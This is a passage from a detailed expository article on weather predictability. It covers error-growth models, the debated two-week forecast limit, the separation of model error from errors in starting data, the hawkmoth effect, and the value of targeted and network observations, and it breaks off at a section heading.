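One forecast was for 8 January 2016, when a cold surge hit northern Europe. The standard forecast, made 15 days earlier, missed it. A second forecast started from conditions that differed from the standard one's by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. It predicted slightly warmer than normal weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, where temperatures were actually near normal. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the standard one differed from the actual weather.

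To see what still smaller errors would do, they fitted a growth law to the results:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a fraction of its saturation value, a is the growth rate in large weather systems, and b is a constant supply of new error from small-scale processes such as convection. Integrating from an initial error ε₀ to a tolerance ε₁ gives the horizon:

T = (1/(a + b)) ln[(aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε₁))]

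If b is zero, T grows without limit as ε₀ shrinks. If b is positive, T stays finite even when ε₀ is zero, and once ε₀ is well below b/a, reducing it further barely increases T. With the fitted values, cutting ε₀ to 10⁻¹⁰ gave nearly the same curve as the one-tenth error. Zhang and colleagues concluded that further improvement might add only hours or minutes. The fit also gave a larger a and a smaller b in winter than in summer, which is consistent with winter's stronger temperature contrasts and weaker convection.

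That conclusion rested on a fitted curve, since their simulations went no lower than one-tenth of the present uncertainty. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) ran simulations from 12 starting dates between October 2016 and September 2017, with the initial uncertainty reduced to 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 per cent of its present level. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent extended predictability by four to five days, and reducing it to 10 per cent achieved almost all of that gain. At about 10 per cent, the main cause of early error growth also changed from the rotational wind to convection and the divergent wind.

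The simulations had a grid spacing of 40 km, too coarse to simulate thunderstorms, so they represented convection with a formula that included random variation. Without the randomness, the horizon was 5 to 10 per cent longer for very small initial errors. The treatment of convection therefore affects the exact limit but does not account for most of it.

| Experiment | Grid spacing | Measure of the horizon | With present initial errors | With near-perfect starting data |
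|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judt | 4 km | Saturation | Not tested | 17 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 km | Saturation | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Selz and colleagues | 40 km | Half of saturation | 8.5 days | 13 days |

The time in the last row would be longer if Selz and colleagues had waited for full saturation, so the three results are closer than they look. They are not fully independent, because two of the teams took their initial errors from the same ECMWF system. All three teams also assumed that their models were perfect. Craig and Selz found that ECMWF's real forecasts reached only seven days by the half-saturation measure, and they attribute the shortfall from 8.5 days to model error.

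Zhang and colleagues checked their model by running a single pair of forecasts with a different model, an American one, at 3 km resolution. The differences between the two forecasts grew at a rate well within the range of the 9 km runs. The pair covered only ten days, so it supports the growth rate but does not show when the differences would have stopped growing.

### Disputes over the figure

The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned how model error affected the growth of uncertainty in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and suggested that a simple formula with a few fitted parameters could estimate the limit. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) answered that model error is irrelevant to an intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a nearly perfect model.

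That is correct as a point of definition, but it does not show that errors grow at the same rate in the model as in the real atmosphere. The doubling time has already fallen from five days to less than two as models improved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models could change their estimate. They think it is more likely to shrink, because finer models will contain more small-scale instabilities. Lorenz suggested in 1982 that including the missing scales could instead lengthen the horizon.

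Shen and colleagues' more basic complaint is that meteorologists often credit the two-week limit to Lorenz's 1969 model when it came from the 1966 report. They quote Lorenz, who wrote of "perhaps three weeks" and added that he could not rigorously defend all his assumptions. His 1969 equations are linear and leave out both friction and baroclinic instability, the main source of growth in mid-latitude storms. Shen and colleagues propose calling the two-week figure a "Predictability Limit Hypothesis". They compare it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, which is also an extrapolation from experience and not a law of physics.

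In a second paper, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), Shen and colleagues challenge the sum itself. The meteorologist Douglas Lilly summed turnover times, whereas Lorenz summed the gaps between saturation times. Shen and colleagues argue that the two methods are not equivalent, that Lorenz's data do not reliably give the factor of 0.63, and that whether the sum converges depends on how one divides up the spectrum. If the wavenumber rises in equal steps instead of doubling, the turnover times are proportional to 1, 2^(−2/3), 3^(−2/3) and so on, and their sum is infinite.

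An anonymous referee replied that the physics determines the steps. In turbulence of this kind no size is special, so the natural step is a fixed ratio, such as a doubling. A calculation with equal steps supports the referee. The nth step changes the wavenumber by only about 1/n of its value, so an error should need only about 1/n of a turnover time to cross it. The terms then become n^(−5/3), which have a finite sum. The referee added that physicists use the same reasoning to explain how energy passes from large eddies to very small ones in a finite time.

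The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that a −5/3 spectrum gives a finite limit, but it is a good reason not to use Lorenz's 1969 model to estimate how long that limit is. The current case for about two weeks depends on the simulations. This limit applies to single forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes. It has been challenged even there, because researchers have produced skilful hindcasts beyond 30 days by optimising the starting state after the event.

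Another dissent is about whether small scales shorten or extend the limit. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used equations for two-dimensional flow without friction and found that many interacting motions can make the large scales more predictable. This conflicts with Lorenz's popular picture, but less with the experiments above, because their fast growth begins in convection, a three-dimensional process that a two-dimensional model leaves out.

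Durran and Gingrich (2014) accept that small-scale errors can spread to larger scales, but doubt that disturbances as tiny as a butterfly's wingbeat matter to real forecasts. In their turbulence model, how much a small initial error degraded the forecast depended on the error's absolute energy and hardly at all on its scale. On a −5/3 spectrum, eddies one metre across have only a ten-thousandth of the energy of systems 1,000 km across. Getting every metre-sized eddy wrong is therefore about as harmful as a 1 per cent error in the winds of the large systems, and no weather service knows those winds to within 1 per cent. When they examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths.

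Selz and colleagues found the same in their experiments. At present levels of uncertainty, the spread of error from small scales is unimportant on average, and it dominates only once that uncertainty is cut by about 90 per cent. Large-scale errors set the practical limit of today's forecasts, while the butterfly effect determines how far that limit can move. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the initial error by 20 per cent would extend forecasts by about one day, and halving it would extend them by about two.

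### Thunderstorms and the tropics

Two weeks is far too long for small-scale weather. In the 9 km forecasts with one-tenth of the present error, Zhang and colleagues found that winds about 5 km above the ground became unpredictable at these lead times:

| Horizontal scale | Horizon with near-perfect starting data |
|---|---|
| Below 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Below 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Below 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |

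Small weather systems turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them saturate sooner. They also depend on convection from the start, whereas convective errors affect a large storm only after they have spread. Zhang and colleagues expect still shorter horizons for rainfall at a given moment and for vertical motion. A forecast can therefore place a storm system correctly several days ahead but have no skill in placing the thunderstorms inside it.

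The limit is longer at the largest scales. In Judt's simulation, errors in patterns more than about 8,000 km across had not saturated after 20 days, partly because mountains and the layout of continents hold some of these patterns in place. Errors in the stratosphere had not saturated either. Some small-scale winds near the ground also stayed predictable for longer than theory suggests. Judt thinks the terrain may be responsible, in which case part of the apparent skill comes from knowing where the hills are.

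Errors grow differently in the tropics because the region lacks the strong temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms. Tropical errors grow quickly in the first hours, since thunderstorms are common, but they don't go through the baroclinic stage that amplifies errors elsewhere. In Judt's simulation, the tropics formed a distinct band of low error by day ten and still had the lowest error of any region on day 20. This does not prove that the tropics have a longer predictability horizon, because tropical winds and temperatures vary less from day to day, which lowers the level at which errors saturate. Judt could not identify what makes tropical errors grow beyond the size of storm clusters. Zhang and colleagues left the tropics out of their estimate because even very high-resolution models may not reproduce the large tropical waves that interact with convection.

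An individual tropical storm can also remain predictable beyond the limit for motions of its size. Seven and a half days into Judt's simulation, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place in both runs and looked much the same, although the error at the scale of its inner structure was already close to saturation.

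## How much forecast error comes from the model, and how much from the starting data?

The experiments behind the two-week limit compare runs of the same model, so they leave out model error. Real forecasts contain errors from both the model and the starting data, and forecasters see only the total. If a forecast puts a storm 300 km too far west, the starting data may have had it in the wrong place or the model may have moved it too slowly, and the final map would look the same either way.

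### Why the two errors are hard to separate

Weather services use the model to make the analysis. Craig and Selz write each cycle of data assimilation as two steps, which look like this if a single number stands for the whole atmosphere:

forecast error = M × (old analysis error) + model error

new analysis error = (1 − K) × (forecast error) + K × (observation error)

M is the factor by which the dynamics multiply an error during the cycle, and K is the weight given to the new observations. If K is 0.3, 70 per cent of the forecast error passes into the new analysis, including any error the model has just added. Craig and Selz find that old information becomes negligible after eight to ten cycles of 12 hours. The initial error of today's forecast therefore includes remnants of model errors from the past four or five days.

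Once a flaw in the model has pushed the forecast off the true path, the atmosphere's instabilities amplify the gap just as they would amplify an error in the starting data.

Even perfect observations could not give a weather model a perfect starting state, because the model's grid cannot represent everything in the real atmosphere. In *Model error in weather forecasting*, Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001) conclude that an imperfect model has no "correct" initial condition, and that the distinction between model error and error in the starting data is useful but somewhat artificial.

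### A growth law with both errors

The growth law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their perfect-model experiments can be extended to cover model error:

dε/dt = (aε + S)(1 − ε)

As before, ε is the squared error as a fraction of its saturation value, and a is the growth rate of small errors. The constant S replaces b, which was the supply of new error from small-scale processes. In real forecasts, S also includes the error the model adds, and fitting the curve gives only the sum of the two.

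The table shows the squared error as a percentage of saturation, using illustrative values. Small squared errors double every two days, so a = (ln 2)/2 per day, and the flawed model adds 1.1 per cent of saturation per day.

| Day | Perfect model, initial error 5% | Flawed model, initial error 5% | Flawed model, no initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | 6 |
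| 5 | 23 | 32 | 13 |
| 7 | 37 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 63 | 75 | 52 |
| 14 | 87 | 93 | 82 |
| Reaches 50% on day | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The error added by the model matters most at the start, while ε is below S/a (about 3 per cent here) and the model adds error faster than the instabilities amplify it. Later the exponential term dominates, and then the factor (1 − ε) slows growth as the error approaches saturation. Without that factor, the perfect model's error on day ten would be 160 per cent of saturation instead of 63 per cent.

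Model error also makes better starting data less useful. Halving the initial squared error extends the perfect model's forecast by 2.1 days but the flawed model's by only 1.1 days, because the flawed model soon adds back much of the error that the better data removed.

### Lorenz's comparison of forecasts with forecasts

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, measured the two kinds of growth without running new simulations. He used the forecasts that ECMWF already issued each day for one to ten days ahead, taking 100 days of them from 1 December 1980. He looked at the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its sea-level value.

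ECMWF's analysis for a Wednesday and the forecast for that day it issued on Tuesday are two slightly different estimates of the same weather. ECMWF had already run its model forward from both to Thursday, Friday and beyond. The rate at which the two runs separate shows how fast the model amplifies a small difference, with no model error involved. Comparing the forecasts with later analyses shows how fast the real error grows. If the model were perfect, errors of the same size would grow equally fast in both comparisons, so any excess growth in the real error measures how much the model could still improve.

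The smallest average difference between two forecasts, 25 metres, took about 3.5 days to double, and the differences levelled off at about 110 metres. Lorenz fitted the equation dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the root-mean-square difference, and got a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. The real forecast error grew about twice as fast as the model's own error growth implied. He then corrected the forecasts statistically to match the real atmosphere's averages and variability, and looked only at the Northern Hemisphere, which had more observations. With these changes, the real error grew only about a third faster than the model's error growth implied.

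From this he estimated that a perfect model could make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would add another two days. But he also considered the possibility that more realistic models would amplify small differences faster, which would cancel part of the expected improvement. Estimates of the time small differences take to double later fell to less than two days, which supports this possibility.

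Lorenz partly recognised a weakness in his method. Where observations are sparse, the analysis stays close to the previous forecast, so a forecast checked against it shares some of its errors and looks better than it is. As these shared errors fade over the next day or two, the measured error rises quickly even if the model is good. Later researchers added the source term S to Lorenz's law and found that, in ECMWF's short-range forecasts, it contributed about as much to error growth as the exponential term did. Shared errors and fast small-scale growth can also raise S, so this result does not mean that model error is half of the total.

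In *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, Magnusson (2026) applied the method to recent ECMWF forecasts. These forecasts are much better than those of 1982, but their predictions of conditions near the ground still have considerable errors.

### Seven, eight and a half, and thirteen days

The most direct estimate of the split comes from Craig and Selz's half-saturation horizons, which correspond to an anomaly correlation of about 0.6.

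| Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's real forecasts | 7 days |
| Perfect model, present starting data | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, near-perfect starting data | 13 days |

According to the 12-case experiment described in the previous section, a perfect model would extend the forecast horizon from about 7 days to 8.5, and near-perfect starting data would then extend it to 13. The illustrative growth law also gives 7 and 8.5 days, so a model that adds error at only about 1 per cent of saturation per day could explain that difference. The law can give 13 days only if S still includes a contribution from small-scale convection when the model is perfect.

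The day and a half probably underestimates the gain from a perfect model. Craig and Selz's perfect-model forecasts start with the uncertainty in present analyses, and some of that uncertainty comes from the present model. A perfect model would also improve the analyses, but this accounting attributes that gain to the starting data. Craig and Selz expect about four days of improvement from better data assimilation, which relies heavily on the model.

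### The case that model error dominates early

Orrell and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about the first three days. They started ECMWF's model from an analysis, ran it for 6 to 24 hours, recorded the error, and repeated this from the next analysis. They then added up these errors as vectors and called the sum the drift. Because each run is short and starts from an analysis, an initial error has little time to grow, so most of the drift should come from the model.

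If the drift were much smaller than the error of an ordinary forecast, chaos would have to explain the difference. In fact the two were nearly equal out to three days. Both also grew in the wrong way for chaos, quickly at first and then more slowly. The errors from one day to the next pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they accumulated like the steps of a random walk:

d(t) = d₁ √(t(1 + 2c) − 2c)

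Here t is the time in days, d₁ is the average drift over one day, and c, which was 0.081, measures how much errors on consecutive days point in the same direction. After three days the drift is 1.8 times its one-day value. When daily errors point in unrelated directions, the squared error grows in proportion to time, as it does in the growth law when S dominates. Orrell and colleagues estimated that amplified error would match the drift only after about five days.

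The choice of error measure affects this result. Orrell and colleagues used total energy, which combines winds and temperatures at all heights north of 30°N. They prefer it because a flaw near the ground or in the stratosphere may take time to affect the air in between. For the 500 hPa height that Lorenz used, the square-root growth usually dominated for only a day or so. *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002) notes that errors in this height can double in a day and a half or less, which makes the weather look much more chaotic than total energy does.

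They also acknowledge that errors in the analysis can grow non-exponentially even when the model is perfect. Small-scale errors that grow within six hours would count towards the drift, and later high-resolution experiments found that these errors grow fastest. The forecasts date from 1999 and 2000, so the result is weak evidence of the size of model error today.

Even if the model supplies most of the new error on day one, amplified error from the starting data can determine whether the forecast still has skill on day eight. But the forecast for a single storm can depend heavily on the model even at long range. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted landfall in New York very accurately, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They attribute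 the difference to the models, but the two centres also produce their own analyses of the starting conditions, so the comparison does not completely isolate the model.

### Can any starting state keep the model near the truth?

Shadowing separates model error from starting-data error more cleanly. A model trajectory shadows the truth for as long as it stays within a chosen distance of it. The researcher searches for the starting state whose trajectory does so for longest. If a state near the one originally used stays close for the length of the forecast, better starting data could have prevented the error, and otherwise the error comes from the model.

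Orrell and colleagues derived a rule for how close the best model trajectory can stay to the truth. If the model drifts a distance d from the truth, the best trajectory starts roughly d/2 to one side of the truth and finishes roughly d/2 to the other. The shadowing distance is therefore at least about half the drift, unless the drift lines up with the directions in which errors grow or shrink.

In one experiment with Lorenz's three equations, the true system had r = 28 and the model had r = 28.1. The model started from 500 points within 0.01 of the true state. At time 0.04 some of its trajectories were still within 0.01 of the truth, but by 0.08 none were. This was long before chaos had time to do much, since the Lyapunov time of this system is about 1.1.

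For ECMWF's model, the drift after six hours was 138 units of the researchers' energy measure. They set the shadowing distance at 45 units, about the size of the starting differences in ECMWF's ensemble. Half the drift reaches 45 units after about four hours, so by their rule no member of such an ensemble should stay that close to the analysis for longer. They didn't check this limit by searching for trajectories, but they did run a search when they treated a finer ECMWF model as the truth and tried to shadow it with two coarser ones. The best trajectories they found were 82 and 114 units away after two days, which is consistent with the rule, though their search method could have missed closer ones.

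The four-hour figure depends on a very strict tolerance. A forecast can leave a 45-unit neighbourhood on the first day and still place storms correctly on the fifth. The result matters more for ensembles, because an ensemble's spread measures uncertainty properly only if the truth could plausibly be one of its members.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) cut a machine-learning model's average ten-day error by 86 per cent by adjusting only the starting state once the outcome was known. This shows that the model has trajectories that stay close to the truth for much longer than its ordinary forecasts suggest. An optimised starting state can also compensate for flaws in the model, however, so the result does not show that initial error caused 86 per cent of the original error.

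### The demon's apprentices

Forecasters usually cope with chaos by giving probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this works only if the model is right. They give Laplace's demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. Both have imprecise observations, but the Senior Apprentice has the true equations, while the Freshman has a slightly wrong model.

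The apprentices forecast the number of fish in a pond, where x is the population as a fraction of the maximum. The Freshman's rule for the next week's value is

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

and the true rule is

x′ = 0.9 · 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 · (16/5) · x(1 − 2x² + x³)

The two rules' predictions for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 possible starting populations. The two sets of forecasts overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the inexact rule gave high probabilities to populations that did not occur and almost no probability to the one that did. They repeated the test with 2,048 sets of starting values, and after eight weeks the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of them.

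The Freshman lost money even with the better four-week forecasts when he opened a casino and used them to set the odds. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each, bet by simple fixed rules, and knew nothing that he did not. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least £10,000. In further trials, most casinos that began with £1 million failed within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

Frigg and colleagues call sensitivity to small errors in the model the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe it as being arbitrarily close to the correct equations but not close to the correct solutions. Frigg and colleagues consider it worse than sensitivity to starting data, because uncertain starting data gradually make a forecaster's probabilities uninformative, while an imperfect model makes them misleading.

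The eight weeks follow from the ordinary horizon formula. The Freshman's rule doubles small errors each week on average, so an error of 0.005 would exceed the whole range of possible populations after eight doublings. Chaos amplifies the model's flaw as it would an initial error of the same size. The Freshman's probabilities fail because his ensemble accounts for uncertainty in the data but not in the model. If he knew the rough size of the flaw, he could add random errors of that size each week, and his forecasts would spread out instead of staying clustered around wrong values.

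Varying a model's starting state does not make up for every flaw in the model. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of the ozone hole, which depends on chemical reactions on polar clouds. A model without those reactions would never produce the hole, whatever its starting state.

### How general is the problem?

The fish pond is one example with one variable. To generalise from it, Frigg and colleagues rely on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its trajectories only slightly, and mathematicians have shown that many systems are not. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that the model is structurally stable, although they describe this part of their case as a plausibility argument without a rigorous proof.

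Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that this is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. They argue that many climate predictions differ from the pond in ways that weaken the analogy. What the argument implies for climate science depends heavily on how broadly one reads it.

Nabergall and colleagues object on mathematical grounds. A system lacks structural stability if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains at least one model that behaves in a qualitatively different way. This does not imply anything about how many nearby models go wrong, how large their errors become or how soon. In a chaotic system, by contrast, almost every nearby starting state leads to a large error, at a rate that a forecaster can calculate. The solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict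 it extremely well.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and argue that model error limits probability forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable. But the objection succeeds against the general argument, because a theorem that gives no error size or timescale cannot show that a particular forecast is useless. The objection does not affect the pond example. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error often destroys a forecast's skill before chaos does, and they conclude that scientists have to check each model against evidence.

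Checking forecast probabilities against outcomes is much easier for weather than for climate. A weather service can collect all the days on which it gave a 30 per cent chance of rain and count how often it rained. If it rained on 50 per cent of them, the service can correct its future probabilities without knowing which part of the model is wrong. A climate scientist forecasting conditions at the end of the century has no comparable record of past forecasts at that range.

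## What is an extra observation worth?

A weather service can measure what an observation is worth by running the same forecast with and without it, then comparing both with what happened. Meteorologists call this a data-denial experiment. In simulations, cutting the initial error by 90 per cent extends the predictability horizon by about four days, but one more observation usually reduces the error by only a tiny fraction of that amount.

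A single temperature shows why. Suppose a short forecast gives it with a typical error σ_b, and n thermometers measure it, each with a typical error σ_o. If all the errors are independent and the service weights everything correctly, the error of the analysis, σ_a, follows from

1/σ_a² = 1/σ_b² + n/σ_o²

If the forecast error σ_b and the thermometer error σ_o are both 1 °C, the first thermometer cuts the error to 0.71 °C and the third to 0.5 °C. Cutting the error by 90 per cent takes 99 thermometers, and the hundredth reduces the remaining error by only half a per cent. Extra observations therefore help most where the forecast is poor and other data are scarce, such as under thick cloud over the open ocean.

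### Choosing where to measure

Targeted observation means taking extra measurements where they should most improve a particular forecast. Forecasters first choose which forecast to improve. Toth and Szunyogh, who helped develop the method in the United States, recommend choosing forecasts of events that are both dangerous and uncertain, since new data can add little to a forecast that is already reliable.

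The next step is to work out where a small error in the analysis would do the most harm. While errors are small, a matrix M carries the initial error e(0) forward to the error at the forecast time, Me(0). Let w list how strongly the forecast quantity, say the central pressure of a storm, depends on each variable at that time. The error in the storm's pressure is then

w · Me(0) = (Mᵀw) · e(0)

The list Mᵀw, called the adjoint sensitivity, gives the effect of a unit error in each starting variable. An adjoint model computes the whole list in one run backwards from the forecast time, whereas testing the variables one by one would take millions of forecasts. A related method computes singular vectors, the patterns of initial error that grow most by the forecast time.

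Both methods show where an error would matter, but neither by itself shows where the analysis is likely to be wrong. The ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF) deals with this by using an ensemble forecast, whose members differ most where the present state is most uncertain. For a single measurement, the expected reduction in the variance of the forecast is

c²/(s² + r)

where s² is the ensemble's variance in the quantity to be measured, r is the variance of the instrument's error, and c is the covariance between that quantity and the later forecast. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the instrument's error is half the ensemble's spread, the measurement removes 20 per cent of the forecast variance, or about 11 per cent of the typical error. The formula does not contain the measured value, so forecasters can compare possible flights before any aircraft takes off.

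*Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes how the US Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme chose where to take extra observations. Forecasters picked storms up to a week ahead and marked where each was likely to strike. The ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF) then ranked a fixed set of flight tracks, using winds and temperatures from three centres' ensembles, and the programme requested a flight two days in advance. The aircraft released dropsondes, instrument packages that measure the air as they fall by parachute. For forecasts a week ahead, the area where extra observations were expected to help most could be as far away as Japan.

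### From early success to no measurable gain

Researchers tested targeted observations on Atlantic storms in 1997, during the FASTEX campaign, and on Pacific storms in 1998, during NORPEX. The first Winter Storm Reconnaissance flights followed in 1999. According to Toth and Szunyogh, one or two aircraft flew in 15 cases that year and released close to 500 dropsondes. Studies of NORPEX and of the 1999 and 2000 flights found that the extra data improved most forecasts, and the United States made the programme operational in 2001.

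Hamill and colleagues tested it again with the flights of early 2011, which covered 98 cases and released 776 dropsondes. They ran ECMWF's assimilation system and model continuously from January to March, once with the dropsondes and once without, and made forecasts up to five days ahead. Both runs also used about ten million other observations. Within 10 degrees of each target, the dropsondes made about as many forecasts worse as better, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The differences over North America as a whole and in rainfall over the United States were not significant either. The dropsondes gave no obvious advantage for high-priority storms.

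They checked both sets of forecasts against the analysis that included the dropsondes, which should have slightly favoured the dropsonde forecasts at short range, so the lack of a gain is more convincing. But they tested only one winter and one forecasting system, and mention that a NASA method found large benefits in several cases from 2012.

*A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) assessed two decades of experiments. Outside the tropics, targeted data typically reduced the average forecast error by less than 10 per cent. The results depended on which cases researchers chose, how they scored the forecasts and which assimilation system they used.

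Targeted observations gave better results for tropical cyclones. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Targeted Observations Project* dates the first research flights through the poorly observed air around them to 1982. Taiwan's DOTSTAR programme has flown similar missions around typhoons since 2003, and the international T-PARC campaign did so in 2008. Majumdar found that targeted observations usually improved forecasts of a cyclone's track. The surrounding winds largely steer a cyclone, and a single aircraft can measure a useful part of them over an ocean with few balloon stations.

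### Atmospheric rivers

After the 2013 study, NOAA suspended its Pacific flights. They resumed in 2016 with the narrower aim of improving forecasts of atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the US west coast's heavy rain and snow. A reservoir manager there may have to decide days ahead whether to release water to prevent a flood or keep it for the summer, so even a modestly better rainfall forecast can be valuable.

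The results of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance depend heavily on the measure used. *Impact of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance Dropsonde Data on NCEP Operational GFS Forecasts* (Tallapragada, 2025) reports experiments with GFS, the main US global model, from a programme that Tallapragada co-leads. NOAA has since added the winter of 2025–26. *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data* (Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for the same winter that removed all dropsondes from ECMWF's system, along with one balloon site and some newly deployed buoys.

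| Winter | Model | Quantity forecast | Average improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (39 missions) | GFS | Heavy rain, in the regions that gained most | About 12% | Tallapragada |
| 2023–24 (40 missions) | GFS | Rain over half an inch or an inch, western US | 1.6–3.2% | Tallapragada |
| 2023–24 | GFS | 500 hPa height five days ahead, Pacific and North America | 1.9% | Tallapragada |
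| 2025–26 | GFS | Moisture transport at the west coast, one and five days ahead | 3.6–6.9% | NOAA |
| 2025–26 | ECMWF | Large-scale pressure and height | No clear change | Lindskog and colleagues |

If errors in the 500 hPa height double every three to four days at that stage, the 1.9 per cent improvement extends the forecast by two to three hours.

The gains for single storms were much larger. For one forecast in February 2020, the dropsondes cut five-day errors in large-scale wind, temperature and pressure patterns by 20 to 31 per cent, but the average gain over that season's 17 missions was very small. Tallapragada calls that forecast a "dropout", meaning an unusually bad one. Researchers who pick out the worst forecasts and ask what would have helped will find larger gains than a forecaster can expect from the next flight.

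The near-zero average at ECMWF is compatible with a real local benefit, because its scores cover large areas and the flights target particular storms on one coast. *Impacts of atmospheric river reconnaissance dropsondes* (2025), from CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, summarises an experiment that the centre and others ran with ECMWF's model. In the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24, dropsondes generally improved rainfall forecasts for the western United States up to four days ahead, except at around 48 hours. In California, the gains came at lead times of 24–36 hours and 72–96 hours, and were larger in the second range. The researchers suggest that the two ranges correspond to flights from California and from Hawaii. GFS forecasts showed gains at the same lead times in 2022–23, which makes a chance result less likely.

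### Why a few soundings add so little

Other instruments already cover much of the atmosphere. In the decade or so before Hamill and colleagues' test, satellites supplied more measurements of wind, temperature and humidity, and aircraft reported more often. Better models and assimilation also improved the short forecast that each new observation corrects. So in the formula for the single temperature, σ_b was smaller and n larger than in the 1990s, and both changes reduce the value of the next measurement.

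A flight may also miss much of the area that matters, since an aircraft has limited range and 10 to 20 dropsondes cannot sample a large region. According to CW3E, an analysis of the 2022 flights found the best results in moderate to strong atmospheric rivers, especially when the dropsondes fell through the core.

Even a well-placed profile can fail to improve a forecast if the assimilation system uses it poorly. A dropsonde measures only one column of air. The system calculates how far to spread each correction, and how a correction to the wind should change the temperature, from estimates of how forecast errors in different places and variables are related. If those estimates are wrong for a particular storm, an accurate measurement can introduce errors nearby. The ETKF was also based on a different assimilation method from the one ECMWF used in 2011, so the flight it rated best may not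 have been the best for ECMWF's forecasts. Hamill and colleagues doubt that this was the main problem.

Old observations also lose their influence on new forecasts within the four to five days that Craig and Selz estimated. If each 12-hour cycle gives new observations a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the contribution of older data falls to 24 per cent after two days and 3 per cent after five. One flight therefore helps the forecasts issued over the next few days, and a lasting improvement requires more flights. Tallapragada found that, during a run of missions in January 2021, a five-day GFS rainfall forecast with dropsondes was as accurate as a two-day forecast without them. This is another single case, but successive flights may have helped because each added data to an analysis that earlier flights had improved.

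Hamill and colleagues proposed using satellites instead of aircraft for targeted observations. Fuel alone for a flight over the central Pacific typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. A geostationary satellite can scan a sensitive area more often without leaving its orbit, and the movement of clouds in its images provides extra wind measurements.

### The value of the whole network

Removing an entire type of instrument has a clearer effect. Lindskog and colleagues withheld data from all drifting buoys from ECMWF's system from December 2025 to February 2026, and forecasts became clearly worse on average, particularly in the Northern Hemisphere. ECMWF uses only surface pressure from these buoys. In a similar experiment with GFS, NOAA found that the error in sea-level pressure was 15.4 per cent larger at the start of the forecast but only about 3 per cent larger from 48 hours on. By then,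 errors from other sources had grown enough to hide most of the difference.

Data-denial experiments are expensive because every test needs its own run of the assimilation system and model. Weather services therefore also use a measure known as forecast sensitivity to observations, which estimates the effect of every observation at once. It compares the error of a 24-hour forecast made after the latest observations with the error of one made without them. An adjoint calculation then traces the difference back to individual observations. For a small correction, each observation's share is roughly

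(measured value − value expected from the previous forecast) × sensitivity of the error to that observation

Hamill and colleagues cite a comparison of three forecasting systems in which, by this measure, only a small majority of observations improve the forecast. Most of the total gain comes from a very large number of observations that each have a small effect. Observations that don't improve the forecast need not come from faulty instruments. Suppose a measurement's typical error is three times that of the forecast it corrects. The best weight for it is 10 per cent, and if the errors are normally distributed, it then moves the estimate closer to the truth only 55 per cent of the time. It still reduces the typical error by 5 per cent, which is worth having if the measurement is cheap.

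Craig and Selz use a reanalysis to estimate how much the growth of the observing network has improved forecasts. ECMWF's operational forecasts gained 1.1 days of skill between 2002 and 2018, measured by the day on which the anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height falls below 80 per cent. Forecasts made from the ERA5 reanalysis gained only 0.3 days. Because a reanalysis uses the same model and assimilation system throughout, this smaller gain should come from changes in the observations. By this estimate, the observing network contributed about a quarter of the total gain, and better models and assimilation contributed the rest.

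The split is not clean, because a better assimilation system gets more from the same satellite, and a test with a fixed system leaves out this joint gain. The quarter also covers only what was added to an already large network over 16 years. Without any observations, forecasts would lose all their day-to-day skill within a few weeks, however good the model.

### The balloon cuts of 2025

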